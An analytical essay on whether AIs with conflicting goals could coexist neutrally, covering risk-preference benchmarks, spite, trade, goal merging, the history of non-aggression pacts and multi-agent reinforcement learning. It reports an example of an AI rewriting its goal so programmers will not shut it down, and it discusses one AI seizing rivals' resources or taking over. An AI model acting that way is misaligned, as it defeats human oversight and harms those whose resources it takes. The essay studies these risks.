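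Satiable AIs, whose goals can be met with limited resources, should at least be hard to recruit into other AIs' conflicts. In Forethought's example, the AI prefers a 51 per cent chance of $394 from people to a 50 per cent chance of the universe from an outsider. Similarly, a third AI that wanted a satiable AI's help against the prime finder would have to make its promise believable, because promising more would achieve very little.

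### Whether training can set the shape

*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) tested how language models choose between a gamble that paid 20 tokens half the time and nothing otherwise, and a sure payment of between 5 and 15 tokens. The researchers repeated each choice 50 times and estimated the sure payment at which a model had no preference. For OpenAI's full-size models, this rose from 7.57 tokens with GPT-4.1 to 9.49 with GPT-5.6, which counts as risk-neutral on the paper's scale. Newer models generally seemed to calculate the average payoff and ignore the context. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was more cautious, and Opus 5.5 was even more cautious and often refused to choose.

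A model may avoid a gamble because it dislikes risk or because it has little use for the extra tokens. Mikaelson and colleagues did not try to separate the two, but this hardly matters for neutrality, since either would make an AI prefer a sure half to an even chance of everything. A more serious limitation is that the choices were between small, even gambles, which are weak evidence of what a model would do if it could seize a rival's machines. Mikaelson and colleagues warn that answers about lotteries may not predict how agents act.

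Training can change these attitudes to some extent. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote first-person descriptions of an agent for which money and computing have "steeply diminishing marginal utility", and trained four open models (two Qwen and two Gemma) to behave as if they had been given such a description. In one test, an agent with $70,000 could choose an 86 per cent chance of gaining $28,000 or a 78 per cent chance of gaining $890,000, and would lose everything if its gamble failed. An agent that fits the description would choose the gamble with the smaller prize.

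On tests in this format, the Gemma models learned to choose almost as they did with the description in their prompt, while the Qwen models improved much less. When Dhoot and colleagues changed the format, for instance by placing the decision inside a longer task, the best-trained Qwen models averaged 90 and 95 per cent, against 46 to 57 per cent for models trained directly on the original test. For the Gemma models, direct training worked as well or better. As side effects, the larger Gemma model became too cautious on every gamble close to the intended point of indifference, and all four models favoured immediate reward more strongly.

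Developers may therefore be able to give AIs more peaceful goals, but they cannot yet do so precisely, and they cannot safely test the result on a real opportunity to seize power. Forethought admits that success depends entirely on whether caution learned from small gambles carries over to a chance to seize power.

### Rewards for beating a rival

Training can also push goals the other way. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* discusses contests that reward programs for rank instead of score, so a rival's failure can count as a gain. Prizes for only the top few also encourage gambling. A program that scores 100 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise may win a prize, but one that reliably scores 90 and finishes between tenth and twentieth never will. The reliable program's designer is in much the same position as the AI that needs three quarters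 of everything.

Suppose training rewards an AI for its lead over its rival, and each holds half the resources, so the lead is zero. Suppose also that a fight would destroy a fifth of the resources and leave the winner with the rest. If the AI wins with probability *p*, its average lead after a fight is 0.8*p* − 0.8(1 − *p*), which is above zero whenever *p* is more than a half. An AI that valued only its own resources would need a chance of winning above 62.5 per cent before it attacked. The damage doesn't deter the AI that values its lead, because it reduces the possible loss as much as the possible gain.

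An AI could learn to harm rivals only to climb the ranking, in which case it would have no reason to harm them where nobody ranked it. It could also come to value the harm for its own sake. Both AIs would score equally well in training, so the developer could not tell from the scores which kind it had produced. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, by Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, focuses on the second motive, which it calls spite.

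Even mild spite can make an otherwise pointless attack attractive. Suppose that in an act of sabotage, the saboteur would lose 0.05 units of value and its rival 0.2. An AI indifferent to its rival's losses would not attack, but one that counted each unit of its rival's loss as more than a quarter of a unit of gain would. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* makes the general point that spite reduces the perceived downside of a conflict and can increase the reward for winning it.

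Punishment and spite can look the same from outside. *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* (2024), a study of human players, distinguishes them by motive. Someone who punishes does harm to change what another person does next, while someone who is spiteful wants the harm itself. Neutral AIs may need to punish intruders to deter them, so a developer that trained out every tendency to harm others could leave its system defenceless. Macé and colleagues also warn that rivals may offer worse terms to an AI that seems less spiteful, but they still think reducing spite is somewhat more likely to help than to harm.

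### When an indifferent AI leaves a region alone

The prime finder need not be spiteful to take the climate modeller's machines. But Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorem about indifferent agents applies only if the attacker recovers all the resources it uses in the raid and has a use for what it gains. If the climate modeller's defences permanently destroy some of the attacker's machines, the first condition fails.

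The theorem also does not cover an AI that wanted a thousand primes and has found them, because more processors would not help it. A weaker theorem applies to this AI. If a suitable raid would gain at least as many resources as it used, at least one optimal plan takes something from the region, but a plan that leaves the region alone may be equally good. The AI has no reason to prefer either plan, so even a slight disadvantage to taking would lead it to leave the neighbour alone.

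An AI that cares about its neighbour's region can still be a danger to it. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's toy universe of 0s and 1s, a planner that gives a weight of 1 to its neighbour's region and 3 to its own will use up a 1 in the neighbour's region to turn a 0 into a 1 in its own. If it gives the neighbour's region a high weight, it changes that region to suit its own preferences, and any optimal plan leaves at most one 0 there. Similarly, a prime finder that cared how the climate modeller's machines were arranged would rearrange them. A neighbour might therefore be safer next to an AI that is completely indifferent to its region, with a strong border between them, than next to one that cares about the region in the wrong way.

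Another remedy is an AI that does not maximise at all. Benson-Tilsen and Soares mention the economist Herbert Simon's idea of an agent that accepts any plan that meets some threshold. They doubt that this is safe, because the agent could meet the threshold by building a powerful maximiser to do the task. The prime finder might accept its half and still build a successor that tried to take more.

Relations between species suggest a more hopeful forecast, in which advanced agents mostly avoid or ignore one another. People could probably wipe out many kinds of jellyfish, but they find it easier to swim somewhere else, and they ignore plankton. A more capable AI would be better at destroying a rival, but also at finding resources elsewhere or working around the rival's territory, so on this view greater power does not make destruction more likely than avoidance.

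People seldom want what jellyfish have, which weakens the analogy with AIs. Where people wanted the land, as in many rainforests, indifference did not protect the animals living there. The prime-finding AI and the climate-modelling AI want the same processors. Greater capability may make both attack and avoidance easier, but not necessarily by the same amount, and an AI's choice depends on how the two compare. Avoidance is most plausible for AIs that need different things, or that have already taken the easily obtained resources and face well-defended neighbours.

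### What trade would add

AIs that need different things can also gain from dealing with each other. Suppose the data centre has two halls. A values the whole of hall 1 at 3 and the whole of hall 2 at 1, and B values them the other way round, perhaps because each hall's processors suit one kind of work. If they split both halls equally, each gets 1.5 + 0.5 = 2. If A trades its half of hall 2 for B's half of hall 1, each gets 3, so strict neutrality would leave each with a third less than it could have.

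Whether the AIs would stay neutral depends largely on which halls they start in. If each already occupies the hall it prefers, neutrality gives each a payoff of 3 and they have nothing to trade. If each occupies the hall the other prefers, neutrality gives each a payoff of only 1, and both would do much better by swapping.

Some writers think compromise and trade are more likely than conflict. Matthew Barnett of Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI, thinks an AI whose goals differed from humanity's would more likely negotiate than fight, because war usually leaves both sides worse off than a settlement would. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein have argued for giving AIs rights to own property and make contracts, so that both AIs and humans would gain more from continuing to deal with each other than from conflict. Human societies provide some support for this view. Religious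 toleration let people with incompatible beliefs live together after long wars, and secure property makes trade a better way than theft to get what a neighbour owns.

However, those arrangements rely on courts and police that are stronger than the parties. Two AIs that no outside authority could compel would be more like rival gangs, which cannot take a broken agreement to court. A preference for settlement also doesn't guarantee the weaker AI much, since the stronger one only has to offer as much as it would lose by fighting. If the stronger AI is growing, even that offer can seem too large. If its holdings double every year, each processor it leaves to the weaker AI today means about a thousand fewer for itself in ten years. An expanding AI would therefore have the strongest reason to take resources early, when agreements between AIs would have little track record.

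Obstacles to trade can preserve neutrality. In the two halls, trade raises each AI's value by 1. If checking that the other has vacated its half would lower each AI's value by more than 1, both do better to leave things as they are.

Distrust works in a similar way. Suppose A has to hand over its half of hall 2 first. If B then keeps its half of hall 1, A is left with 1.5, compared with 2 if it had not traded. A will take that risk as long as the chance of being cheated is below two thirds. This threshold is high, which suggests that fear of cheating alone will not stop a trade with large gains, provided that the transfer does not also make B strong enough to attack.

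Neutrality is more likely when the AIs have little to trade. Suppose each AI values its favourite hall at 2.1 and the other at 1.9. Splitting both halls equally gives each AI 2, while swapping shares so that each has the whole of its favourite gives 2.1. The swap isn't worthwhile if checking for cheating uses up more than 0.1, or if the chance of being cheated is above about 10 per cent. AIs that both run on ordinary electricity and general-purpose processors may be in this position, though they also have more to fight over than AIs with different needs.

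### Merging instead of trading

Wei Dai, a computer engineer and longtime writer on AI, expects advanced AIs to be able to coordinate much more easily than people, for example by merging their utility functions. A merged agent that gave equal weight to both goals would use hall 1 for A's work and hall 2 for B's. Because the two AIs would have become one, neither could cheat the other, and both goals would do as well as under trade.

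The outcome of a merger also depends on how each goal's value grows with resources. Suppose the AIs merge over a single pool of identical processors, and the new agent maximises 0.6 times A's value plus 0.4 times B's. If value rises with the square root of resources, the agent gives A's goal about 69 per cent of the pool and B's goal 31 per cent. If value rises in proportion to resources, it gives A's goal everything, because each processor adds more to the weighted total there. An AI with a proportional goal would therefore insist on a treaty that fixed the shares, and the merged agent would then be enforcing a permanent division more than pursuing a common goal.

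The main objection to this forecast is that merging requires even more trust than trading. Each AI has to be sure that the new agent weighs the goals as agreed and that the other AI has handed over everything. If one AI kept a hidden data centre running its old program, it could let the merged agent serve half its goal and later take the rest by surprise. An AI with a secret advantage would also have to reveal it for the weights to reflect it.

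*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) explains how an AI might change its own goal to be trusted. It would do so if it expected the change to serve its old goal better, cared how others treated it, and knew they could see at least part of the new goal. In the paper's example, a paperclip maker starts to value its programmers' wishes as much as paperclips so that they will not switch it off. Later it searches its own code for a hidden mechanism that an earlier version might have planted to restore the old goal. If an AI cannot easily rule out such a mechanism in itself, a rival would find it even harder to do so.

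An AI could use the same method to stay neutral, by adding a heavy penalty for breaking a promise not to attack and leaving the rest of its goal alone. The prime finder would still want primes and have no interest in climates, but it would no longer want to seize the machines that simulated them. But Miller and colleagues point out that an AI able to rewrite its goals is harder to trust on reputation alone, since the agent that earned the reputation may no longer exist.

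They also suggest that competition could make goals converge. Many AIs competing to survive would each gradually trade their original goal for one that others trusted more, until all had nearly the same goal and the paperclip maker cared very little about paperclips. This would not necessarily bring peace, because if the shared goal were survival, each AI would want its own survival, and a processor running one AI could not run another at the same time.

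### Whether one AI would take everything

Neutrality would also end if one AI gained control of all the others. Bostrom considers it a serious possibility that the first superintelligence would get a large enough lead to take over completely, and would use it to do so. He calls such a lead a "decisive strategic advantage" and the resulting sole power a "singleton". Miller and colleagues write that an AI so far ahead would not need to change its goal to please anyone.

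Some support for this forecast comes from mathematical results about keeping options open. Thorstad discusses an example by Turner and colleagues in which an agent must enter one of two rooms or shut down. In the right-hand room, it can stay in either of two places or move between them. In the left-hand room, it can stay in only one place, and if it shuts down, it has no further choices. By their measure, going right gives the agent the most power and shutting down the least. But the example contains no one who might object to the agent's choice. Thorstad argues that the leading defences of instrumental convergence do not establish that AIs would seek power in the way the forecast requires.

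Trying to take everything is much riskier when there are several rivals. Suppose five AIs each hold a fifth of the resources, and one of them must defeat the other four in turn to end up with 0.8 of the total. If it values resources in proportion to their amount, it attacks when its chance of winning all four fights is above 0.2/0.8, or 25 per cent. A 70 per cent chance in each fight is just too low, because 0.7⁴ is about 24 per cent. If it values resources by the square root of their amount, it needs a 50 per cent chance overall, or slightly more than 84 per cent in each fight.

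A large enough lead removes this protection. An AI with a 95 per cent chance of winning each fight would win all four fights 81 per cent of the time. It would attack whichever kind of goal it had, unless a fifth of the resources already gave it all it could use and it thought peace was more than 81 per cent likely to last.

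## What the history of rival states shows

No state has ever had a lead large enough to rule all the others, so states with incompatible aims have had to live side by side. Hedley Bull's *The Anarchical Society* (1977) gives one account of how they do so. Bull argued that the members of any society, whatever else they want, need some limit on violence, some confidence that others will keep their promises, and some security of possession, because they can pursue little else without these. States therefore have a reason to support rules protecting these things even if they agree on nothing more. Bull called these rules "rules of coexistence" and distinguished them from rules that organise cooperation.

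Terry Nardin made a similar distinction in *Law, Morality, and the Relations of States* (1983). Members of a purposive association, such as a charity, work together for a shared end. Members of a practical association may have different, even incompatible, ends and merely accept the same limits on how they pursue them. Drivers on a motorway, for example, all keep to the same side while heading to different places. Wolfgang Friedmann had applied the idea to treaties in *The Changing Structure of International Law* (1964). In his account, the older law of coexistence mostly requires states to refrain from acts such as entering each other's territory, while a newer law of cooperation requires them to act together on matters like health and trade.

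Two neutral AIs would need only a law of coexistence. The prime finder and the climate modeller could both follow the rule that each runs programs on its own machines, without caring about the other's work. But Bull also observed that historical societies of states, from the Greek cities to modern Europe, grew up within a common culture, which made it easier to agree on rules and interpret them the same way. AIs that had learned from the same human texts might have a partial substitute for a common culture.

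### Two doctrines of coexistence

In April 1954, India and China signed an agreement on trade with Tibet, which China had annexed. Its preamble contained the Five Principles of Peaceful Coexistence: respect for each other's territory and sovereignty, non-aggression, non-interference in internal affairs, equality and mutual benefit, and peaceful coexistence. The agreement lapsed in June 1962, and in October the two countries went to war over their Himalayan border. They had promised to respect each other's territory without agreeing on where the border lay. Each believed it was the holder of the disputed land, so both fought, as can happen in the hawk-dove game.

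The Soviet version was ambiguous in a different way. Nikita Khrushchev told the Communist Party's congress in 1956 that war with the capitalist states was not inevitable. In a 1959 *Foreign Affairs* article, he compared the two blocs to neighbours who may dislike each other but have to get along because neither wants to move house. Yet the party's 1961 programme described peaceful coexistence as a form of class struggle, and Khrushchev promised support for "wars of national liberation" against colonial and pro-Western governments. Many Western critics concluded that the doctrine was a way to continue the rivalry by means other than war, or a pause until the balance of power shifted in the Soviet Union's favour. The Chinese leadership, by contrast, accused Khrushchev of abandoning the revolution.

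Both readings fit part of the record. The doctrine ruled out war between the blocs, and the United States and the Soviet Union never fought one. But it did not rule out arming the other side's enemies, as the Soviet Union did in Vietnam and the United States did in Afghanistan. The party did not drop the reference to class struggle until 1986, under Mikhail Gorbachev. An AI that followed the 1961 doctrine would never break into its rival's machines itself, but it might give a third AI the tools to do so. I would not count that as neutral coexistence, though it is much better than open war.

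### How most states get along

Political scientists have tried to measure what lies between war and friendship. In *Thinking about Peace*, Diehl (2016) complains that most research treats peace as the absence of war. By that definition, American relations with North Korea would count as peaceful, because there has been no sustained fighting since 1953. With Gary Goertz and Alexandru Balas, he developed a five-level scale, which they used in their book *The Puzzle of Peace* (2016).

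| Level | Typical relationship | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Severe rivalry | Constant, high hostility, with war a standing risk | India and Pakistan |
| Lesser rivalry | Strong enmity, but clashes are rarer and sometimes indirect | The United States and Nicaragua under the Sandinistas |
| Negative peace | Neither close friends nor bitter enemies | Egypt and Israel after Camp David |
| Warm peace | Similar foreign policies and close ties, without joint institutions for making decisions | The United States and the United Kingdom |
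| Security community | War is unthinkable, and institutions make some decisions jointly | Many pairs of European Union members |

According to Diehl, most relationships between states fall in the middle category, which suggests that states do not usually end up as either enemies or partners. This is probably the most encouraging fact in the historical record for anyone who hopes AIs could stay neutral.

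Negative peace is not quite neutrality. Our World in Data's *Number of country-pairs with 'negative peace' relationship* (2025) defines it as a relationship in which two countries have resolved some of their important disputes, rarely use violence over the rest, and have governments that talk regularly, but still maintain plans for war. Two AIs could leave each other alone without any diplomacy, and they might be safer if neither kept a plan of attack. Diehl also describes a seven-step scale by Christian Davenport that runs from "opposition" to "mutuality". Its midpoint, "indifference", is closer to neutral coexistence between AIs.

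The choice of which pairs to count also matters. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP, 2023) gives monthly conflict scores for 2,631 pairs of states between 1900 and 2015, while the 193 present members of the United Nations could form 18,528 pairs. Leaving out countries that have almost nothing to do with each other is sensible, because they are merely separated. But the scores run from 0, for no violent conflict, to 1,000, for rivalry with severe military confrontations, so a score of 0 could describe either states on close terms or states with almost no contact.

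Some negative peace has lasted a long time. Our World in Data's examples are Finland and its eastern neighbour, at negative peace since 1944, and Egypt and Israel, since 1989. (Diehl puts the start for Egypt and Israel about a decade earlier, which shows how much the coding depends on judgement.) Neither peace consisted simply of two states leaving each other alone. Finland, the weaker side, had lost two wars to the Soviet Union and for decades avoided policies that might provoke Moscow. A 1948 treaty also bound it to resist any attack on the Soviet Union through Finnish territory. The United States has helped to pay for the peace between Egypt and Israel by giving both large amounts of aid, and an international force monitors the Sinai between them.

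Finland's case also shows that neutrality can end without either party breaking it. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Finland applied to join NATO and became a member the following year. Russia had not attacked Finland, but its attack on Ukraine was enough to change what the Finns expected from it.

Diehl, Goertz and Gallegos (2021) report in *Peace data* that the clearest changes between 1900 and 2015 were a decline in rivalries and an increase in security communities. France and Germany were severe rivals for much of the late nineteenth century and the first half of the twentieth, and now share a currency. This general movement towards cooperation supports the suspicion that peace between capable parties tends to turn into a closer relationship than neutrality.

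A large middle category does not show that individual pairs of states stay in it for long, because new pairs may keep entering it. Decolonisation created dozens of states after 1945, and most had no history of rivalry or friendship with one another. If 2 per cent of the pairs at negative peace left it every year, half of any starting group would be gone after about 34 years, but the category would stay the same size as long as new pairs replaced them. AI developers also release new systems all the time, so many pairs of AIs might be neutral at any given moment only because they have not yet had time to become anything else.

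### Borders that other states defend

*The Puzzle of Peace* explains the growth of peace since 1945 mainly by changes in how states treat territory. According to Flaherty's summary in *New Book Moves Beyond Defining Peace as the Absence of War*, territory had been by far the greatest source of wars between states, and new norms prohibited using force to acquire it or resolve disputes over it. If that is right, states could keep their incompatible aims as long as they stopped using force to pursue them.

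The wording of a territorial integrity norm seems to matter. *Territorial Integrity Treaties and Armed Conflict over Territory* compares general guarantees of territorial integrity with treaties that forbid only gains made by force. Over two centuries, the general norm reduced conflict over territory, while the narrower treaties were associated with more of it. The narrower treaties may have caused conflict by leaving other kinds of gain open to dispute, or states may have signed them where conflict was already likely. The study also finds that the norm works mostly through pressure from other states that have accepted it, and less through a treaty's direct effect on its parties.

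Outsiders who are vulnerable themselves have a selfish reason to apply that pressure. Suppose each of three AIs could gain 2 units by seizing machines from one neighbour, but would lose 3 to the other neighbour if seizure became normal. Each then does better if everyone respects the existing division of machines, even though none of them cares about the others. An AI too strong to be robbed would gain its 2 units and lose nothing, so the rule would hold only if the other two could penalise it. States have the same difficulty with great powers. Two AIs alone in a data centre would have no third party to apply pressure unless their developers or operators did so.

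### Whether promises not to attack work

Non-aggression pacts are the treaties closest to neutral coexistence, because the signatories promise not to attack each other but don't promise to help. Michaela Mattes and Greg Vonnahme examined 75 of these pacts in *Contracting for Peace* (2010) and found that signatories were less likely to come into military conflict, though the effect weakened over time. They explain that states sign while they are still rivals, and that the public promise discourages attack because a government that breaks it loses credibility with other states and perhaps with its own supporters.

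Whether pacts prevent fighting is hard to test because states choose whom to sign with. Suppose half of all pairs of states are calm, with a 1 per cent chance of fighting in any year, and half are tense, with a 4 per cent chance. Suppose pacts have no effect, but 80 per cent of the calm pairs sign one and only 20 per cent of the tense pairs do. Pairs with a pact will then fight at a rate of 1.6 per cent a year and pairs without one at 3.4 per cent, so pacts will appear to cut the risk by about half.

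The bias can also go the other way. Suppose 80 per cent of the tense pairs and 20 per cent of the calm ones sign, and every pact halves the risk of fighting. Then 1.7 per cent of the pairs that signed will fight, compared with 1.6 per cent of those that didn't, so an effective pact will look slightly harmful. Some researchers have found that pacts reduce conflict, some that they make no difference, and some that they are associated with more of it.

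Mattes and Vonnahme dealt with part of the problem by studying only states that were in a position to fight each other, so that pacts between distant countries with no quarrel could not inflate the result. But even among these states, the pairs that chose to sign may have differed from the rest.

Lupu and Poast (2016) argue in *Team of former rivals* that states sign non-aggression pacts when a rivalry is already over. The former rivals know that they no longer intend to fight, but outsiders do not, and may hold back trade or military cooperation for fear of being caught in a war. The former rivals sign a pact to let them know. Using treaties signed between 1900 and 2001, Lupu and Poast studied how soon groups of two or more states formed a pact. For each group, they calculated the share of its possible pairs whose rivalry had ended in the previous ten years. A group of three states has three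 pairs, so one ended rivalry gives a share of a third.

The main result of *Aid for Non-aggression* (Williams 2025) is that a group of states in which every pair had recently ended a rivalry was 416 per cent more likely to form a pact than a group in which no pair had, or about five times as likely. If the effect grows with the share of such pairs in the way that is standard for the paper's statistical model, one ended rivalry among three states would raise the rate by about 73 per cent.

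If Lupu and Poast are right that most signatories are pairs of states with calm relations, comparing them with all other pairs overstates how well pacts work. If Mattes and Vonnahme are right that active rivals sign, the same comparison understates it.

In *Allying for Peace*, Long, Nordstrom and Baek (2007) tried to correct for the choice statistically. They defined alliances broadly enough to include pure non-aggression pacts, and measured how long each pair of allies between 1816 and 2001 went without a dispute in which both used force. Of 3,695 periods of alliance, 135 ended in such a dispute. They counted three possible promises: not to use force against the ally, not to help its enemies, and not to interfere in its domestic politics. Each promise went with a 37 per cent lower risk of conflict at any given time, and all three together with a 75 per cent lower risk.

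Long and colleagues then added a model of how alliances form, using 3,056 cases in which a pair allied and a random sample of 58,108 yearly observations of pairs that did not. The model predicted alliance from factors such as distance, past hostility, strategic rivalry and similarity of government. The basic results held. But as they acknowledge, this corrects for the decision to form an alliance, not for the choice of promises in it. Allies that expected to get along may have found it easier to promise not to attack.

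Alliances with a permanent commission to arbitrate disputes had a risk of conflict about 3.7 times as high as those without one. Long and colleagues take this as evidence that some institutions fail to keep the peace, or even make conflict more likely, but allies may have set up a commission because they already expected to quarrel. A shared land border had a larger effect, multiplying the risk by almost seven, and two AIs in the same building are also close neighbours.

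### What the signatories wanted

Researchers also disagree about which treaties count as non-aggression pacts. Lupu and Poast's data contain 137, but only 29 have that name. Many of the others are friendship treaties, which newly independent states often signed to open diplomatic relations. Chicago Policy Review's *Why Do Former Rivals Form Non-Aggression Pacts?* notes a spike in the early 1990s. The spike came largely from former Soviet republics, many of which had never been rivals. Statistics that mix these treaties with pacts between enemies provide little evidence about whether a pact can restrain an enemy.

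The treaties called nonaggression pacts are less reassuring. Twenty-two of the 29 date from 1925 to 1941. The Soviet Union signed twelve of them and Nazi Germany six. Both states wanted to change the borders of eastern Europe, and both had reason to fear that their neighbours would unite before they were ready to fight. They could appear peaceful and make a common front less likely by offering each neighbour a separate pact.

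Poland signed non-aggression agreements with both Germany and the Soviet Union. Its leader, Józef Piłsudski, compared the position to sitting on two stools, and doubted that peace with Germany would last five years. The agreement with Germany, signed in January 1934, was supposed to last ten years. Germany invaded after five years and seven months, and the Soviet Union followed sixteen days later. The pact between Germany and the Soviet Union, which secretly divided the region between them, lasted 22 months.

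Piłsudski had good reason to sign, since Poland gave up little and gained time. But an AI planning to attack once it was stronger would also have reason to sign, and would gain most by offering the same terms to every potential member of a coalition against it. By Kydd's reasoning, the promise would be informative only if keeping it for a while put an aggressor at a disadvantage, for example by requiring it to open its machines to inspection.

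Settling a border may prevent more conflict than promising not to attack. Stanford FSI's *Claims, treaties, and resolution of territorial disputes* reports that Schultz and Jones found much less military conflict after states had signed a treaty dividing disputed territory. The way the treaties divided the land did not fully explain the difference. Fear of the penalties for breaking a treaty might explain the rest, but states violated simple non-aggression pacts more often, which suggests that signing a treaty does little by itself to restrain them. India and China promised not to attack each other but left their border unsettled, and the promise worked poorly.

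Aid may also make a pact more believable. Williams studied 30 donor countries and more than 150 recipients after the Cold War, and found that donors gave more to countries with which they had non-aggression pacts. For example, the United States and Russia signed an agreement in 1992 that included a promise not to use force against each other, and American aid to Russia soon rose from nothing to over a billion dollars a year. Outsiders responded to a pact with more trade and investment only to the extent that aid accompanied it, so they seem to have put little trust in a promise alone. If AIs judged pacts the same way, two AIs could convince others of their neutrality only by helping each other, and they would then no longer be strictly neutral.

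### Whether a truce can outlast the balance of power

John Rawls thought that peace based on self-interest was not really stable. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he compares a modus vivendi to a treaty between two states with opposed aims, written so that neither gains by breaking it. Each state is still ready to pursue its aims at the other's expense if conditions change. Rawls considered the toleration between Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century a modus vivendi, since either side would have suppressed the other if it had become dominant. He hoped instead for an "overlapping consensus", in which people with different beliefs support the same principles for their own moral reasons and keep supporting them when power shifts.

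The prime finder and the climate modeller face the same commitment problem. How far the balance of power must shift before one of them attacks depends on how destructive a fight would be. In the earlier example, a fight would destroy a fifth of the resources. If two AIs hold half each and value resources in proportion to the amount, their truce holds as long as each one's chance of winning is between 37.5 and 62.5 per cent. If a fight would destroy more than half the resources, neither would attack even if it were certain to win.

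Historical evidence suggests this is somewhat optimistic. *Military Spending and War* (Benmelech and Monteiro, 2025) finds that military spending makes wars more costly but only modestly less likely. Governments misjudge their chances of winning, and the people who start a war do not always bear its costs. An AI might do better on both counts, or it might misjudge its chances in a kind of war that nobody has fought.

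John Gray defended the modus vivendi in *Two Faces of Liberalism* (2000). He argued that people will never agree on the best way to live, because there are many good ways and no common measure for ranking them, so a peace that depended on common values would never come. He thought that people with different values need common institutions instead, and that nearly every way of life has some interest that peace serves. His argument relies heavily on this last claim. It seems true of human ways of life, but it would be false of an AI whose goal required three quarters of the data centre, because that AI would get nothing from peace.

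John Thrasher and Kevin Vallier question the other half of Rawls's contrast, the stability of a moral consensus. In *The Fragility of Consensus* (2015), they argue that such a consensus can also break down, because each person needs assurance that the others sincerely accept the shared principles, and public declarations are easy to fake. In *Political Stability in the Open Society* (2018), they look for stability in basic rules that can survive continuing disagreement while particular laws and institutions change under them. Their work is a reason to stop treating consensus as the safe alternative to a truce, more than it is a defence of truces. Two AIs that both claimed to value peace for its own sake would have the same problem of proving it.

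Rawls allowed that a modus vivendi could grow into a firmer agreement. People may at first tolerate their neighbours because they are too weak to persecute them, then get used to it and raise children who think persecution is wrong. I find this the most hopeful part of his account and the hardest to apply to machines. An AI that protected its terminal goal against change would not come to value restraint through practice. Its developer could retrain it to value restraint, but that change would not result from its coexistence with other systems.

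### What does not carry over to AI systems

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that every human society has rules against violence and theft because people are easy to hurt, roughly equal in strength, only somewhat altruistic, and short of resources. He imagined people with impenetrable shells, like giant land crabs, who could extract their food from the air and for whom a rule against violence would have little point. An AI with backups beyond its rival's reach would be partly in that position, though it would still need electricity.

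As Hart noted, states differ more in strength than individuals do, but the people in them share the same needs. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev disagreed about almost everything, but neither wanted his own country destroyed. Soldiers can also refuse to fight, and voters get tired of paying for wars. These needs and pressures can restrain rival states even when they share no political goal. An AI that wants only prime numbers has none of these needs and no population to restrain it.

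Power also shifts slowly between states. A country whose economy grows 7 per cent a year faster than its rival's takes about ten years to double its relative size, which gives both countries time to renegotiate. An AI can run copies of itself on any machines it acquires almost at once, and could give them all a better method of attack the same day, although it cannot build power plants overnight. Peaceful transitions between states are therefore weak evidence that shifts this fast would also be peaceful.

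A state that loses a war usually survives it. In *State Death* (2007), Tanisha Fazal found that conquerors often eliminated states before 1945 but almost never did so afterwards. A state whose rival breaks a promise can therefore expect to survive to retaliate or warn others, which is part of why a reputation for keeping promises is worth having. An AI without a safe backup might not survive to do either.

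Finally, it is usually clear which state has made a promise. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Russia took over its place in the nuclear arms treaties, but it had to negotiate with Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan over the missiles on their soil. This single succession involved only a few governments and still took years to settle. If the prime finder started a thousand modified copies of itself in one night, the climate modeller would quickly have to work out which of them were still bound by the old promise.

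## Experiments with agents trained by reward

Researchers can rerun a simulated world many times and change one condition at a time, which they can't do with the history of states. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, they put several agents in a shared environment and train each by reward. An agent starts by acting almost at random. When an action brings more reward than the agent's network predicted, training adjusts the network so the agent takes that action more often in similar situations. All the agents are learning at once, so each has to adapt to neighbours whose behaviour keeps changing.

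Training agents by reward suits the question because the designer chooses each agent's reward. If an agent earns points only for collecting apples, it gains nothing from a neighbour's loss in itself, and any attack it learns is a way of getting apples. The agents can also reach each other, so a lack of attacks is stronger evidence of neutral coexistence than it would be if they were kept apart.

### Scarcity and aggression

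In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues had two agents collect apples on a small grid in a game called Gathering. An apple was worth 1 point and grew back after a fixed delay. Each agent could also fire a beam, and two hits removed the other agent from the game for a set time. Hits did not change either agent's points. The researchers varied how quickly the apples grew back and how long a removed agent stayed away. They trained agents for 40 million steps under each combination and measured how often the agents fired.

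The agents learned to fire often when apples were scarce or removal lasted a long time, and less often when apples were plentiful or removal was short. To see roughly why, suppose the grid yields one apple every five steps, and either agent could collect them all. If they share, each earns 0.1 points per step. An agent that spends five steps aiming gives up half a point. If its rival then stays away for 25 steps, the agent collects an extra 2.5 points. If the rival stays away for only five, the agent only recovers the half point. If apples grow faster than one agent can pick them, the agent gains nothing by removing its rival. In the experiment, agents did not learn to attack when apples were extremely abundant.

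This is more encouraging for neutrality than Benson-Tilsen and Soares's argument that abundance elsewhere gives an agent no reason to pass up nearby resources. But an agent in Gathering has one body and can pick only so many apples. The prime finder would have no such limit, because it could run more copies of itself on any processors it seized.

Leibo and colleagues call the length of removal the "conflict cost", but it is a cost to the victim. A longer removal makes a successful attack more rewarding, because the attacker has the apples to itself for longer, whereas a cost to the attacker would discourage attacks.

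Agents that gave more weight to future rewards were more aggressive, probably because an attack takes time now and brings extra apples only later. In Powell's bargaining model, patience also made war more likely, but there the patient side was trying to avoid years of bad terms.

More capable agents were not always more aggressive. In Gathering, larger networks produced more aggressive agents. Picking apples requires little attention to the other agent, but hitting a moving target is difficult, so agents with small networks were peaceful partly because they were bad at fighting. However, giving agents a larger store of past experience to learn from made them less aggressive, because it improved their dodging more than their aim. In a second game, Wolfpack, two wolves earned more reward by catching their prey together, and larger networks led to more cooperation because hunting together was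 the harder skill. The effect of ability on aggression therefore depends partly on whether attacking is harder to learn than avoiding attack or working together.

The researchers also paired peaceful agents with aggressive ones to see what each combination earned. Most of the social dilemmas that resulted were Prisoner's Dilemmas. Two aggressive agents typically took turns removing each other, so each had some time alone with the apples. A peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never had that time, so it would have earned more by fighting back.

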